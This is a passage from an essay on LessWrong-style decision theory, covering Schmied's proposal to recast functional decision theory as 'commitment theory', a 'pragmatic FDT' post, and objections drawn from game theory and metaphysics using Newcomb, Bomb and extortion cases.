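Schmied's post tries to get around the impasse by giving up the word "rational". He suggests that LessWrong writers were wrong to think they were doing decision theory. Decision theorists study which choices are rational, whereas "commitment theorists" study how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

Both sides agree that an agent should bind herself in advance not to pay an accurate blackmailer, if she can. Schmied therefore invites the reader to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He says anyone who makes it will choose as an FDT agent does, without having to believe that the choices are rational or that she can change the past.

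Schmied tests this on a clearer version of Bomb, in which the safe box sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a real bomb in the other box. The committed agent weeps, rages at the predictor and reaches for the glitter box, but finds she can't betray her past self and takes the box with the real bomb. Schmied compares this to getting up early because you told yourself to the night before.

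The post concedes a lot to FDT's critics, since its agent is now moved by loyalty instead of utility. If she would rather burn than live with having broken faith, a CDT agent with her feelings would take the bomb too. If she is unable to take the glitter, she isn't making a decision.

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but this is true only of a narrower version. Suppose that an agent learns that Omega's coin has landed tails, and only then hears of the great commitment. Before the toss, it would have been good to commit to paying, so the commitment as Schmied words it requires her to hand over $100. But she now expects to do better by committing only to policies that look good given what she already knows. One reader made this point, saying that the commitment would make him updateless only about things he learned afterwards. He thought this avoided some of the wildest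 consequences of updateless theories, but that it didn't go far enough and wasn't elegant.

Yudkowsky raised a similar objection about predictors. A CDT agent who makes such a commitment becomes what LessWrong users call "Son-of-CDT", which differs from FDT and, he said, loses every race to commit first. Schmied answered that the difference matters only if someone had already modelled the agent closely enough to tell the two apart, and that nobody has modelled a human that closely. Schmied is probably right about humans, but the agreement with FDT then depends on nobody having done so.

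Another reader would pay a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but he would not burn to death for that reason. He accepted that he would do worse overall as a result. A third thought the concession left hardly anything of philosophical interest, because classical decision theorists already agree about what to do if you first commit to an algorithm and then follow it. The interesting claim had been that decision theory *requires* us to think of our choices in that way.

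Schmied doesn't hold the view he recommends. He told Easwaran that functional decision theorists make the stranger claim that the correct act is the one that looks irrational locally. He said he thinks they are right but don't explain why.

### Pragmatic FDT

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, which appeared five days before Schmied's post, concedes a different point, MacAskill's objection that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Either it computes something different or its makers use the sign the opposite way, and nothing inside the machine determines which is true.

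The post's solution is to drop that question. Its agent treats two processes as equivalent if she can relabel the inputs and outputs of one to get those of the other, and she acts on the equivalence only if she gains by it. If she finds no such relabelling, she follows CDT. She takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction only on whether she is Scottish or English, and one box if it simulates her. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real.

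The dispute about acts and policies remains after this repair. The post compares Bomb to ransomware, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but in the rare case where the extortionist misjudges it, the company loses its data. The post describes that loss as a consequence of following a good policy in a game. Critics judge the choice made in that rare case, while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

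Game theory doesn't obviously favour the defenders. Since Reinhard Selten's work, many game theorists have rejected plans that a player would want to abandon at some point in the game, and a company that refuses after its data are gone is following such a plan. The post acknowledges that game theorists have long argued about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits whoever made it.

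A reader answered that no conflict remains. A policy of never paying can be rational, and so can paying once the extortionist has struck, provided that paying doesn't invite further attacks. On this view, CDT identifies the rational decision in the present situation and FDT identifies the rational policy across situations, so a rational policy sometimes leads to irrational decisions. This is also Easwaran's view, and the company's director still has to decide whether to pay.

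### When both sides accept every conditional

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the difference between LessWrong and academic decision theory to a disagreement about what the project is and what words like "right" mean. We can test this by dropping those words. Suppose two people each stand before a full box, accept every figure in the table above and agree not to say "rational". One takes both boxes and the other leaves box A behind. They no longer disagree about a definition, but they still act differently and would give a friend different advice.

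The one-boxer and the two-boxer both accept that nearly all one-boxers find a full box, so that fact doesn't settle their disagreement. If the one-boxer says she cares how she would have fared had the box been empty, she is describing her values, and neither of them has to be mistaken.

A functional decision theorist might instead say that a good policy makes the acts that belong to it right. Andreou examines arguments of this kind in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. They distinguish evaluating actions directly from evaluating ways of deliberating, then defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads the agent to choose against her preferences. A two-boxer can accept this distinction and still deny that the benefits of a way of deliberating justify such a choice.

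Schmied thinks the remaining dispute is about metaphysics. In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that LessWrong-style decision theory makes full sense only with metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true. Under his post, a reader objected to saying that the agent in Bomb changes the past. The reader thought her decision determines how much weight the situation she sees had all along, compared with the other possibilities. Schmied replied that this amounts to saying that what she sees is, in some sense, almost certainly not real. If so, the one-boxer and the two-boxer disagree about what exists as well as how to score it. But someone can also keep her prior while believing that the box in front of her is real and the empty one never was, and she still has to give the two-boxer a reason for leaving the $1,000.
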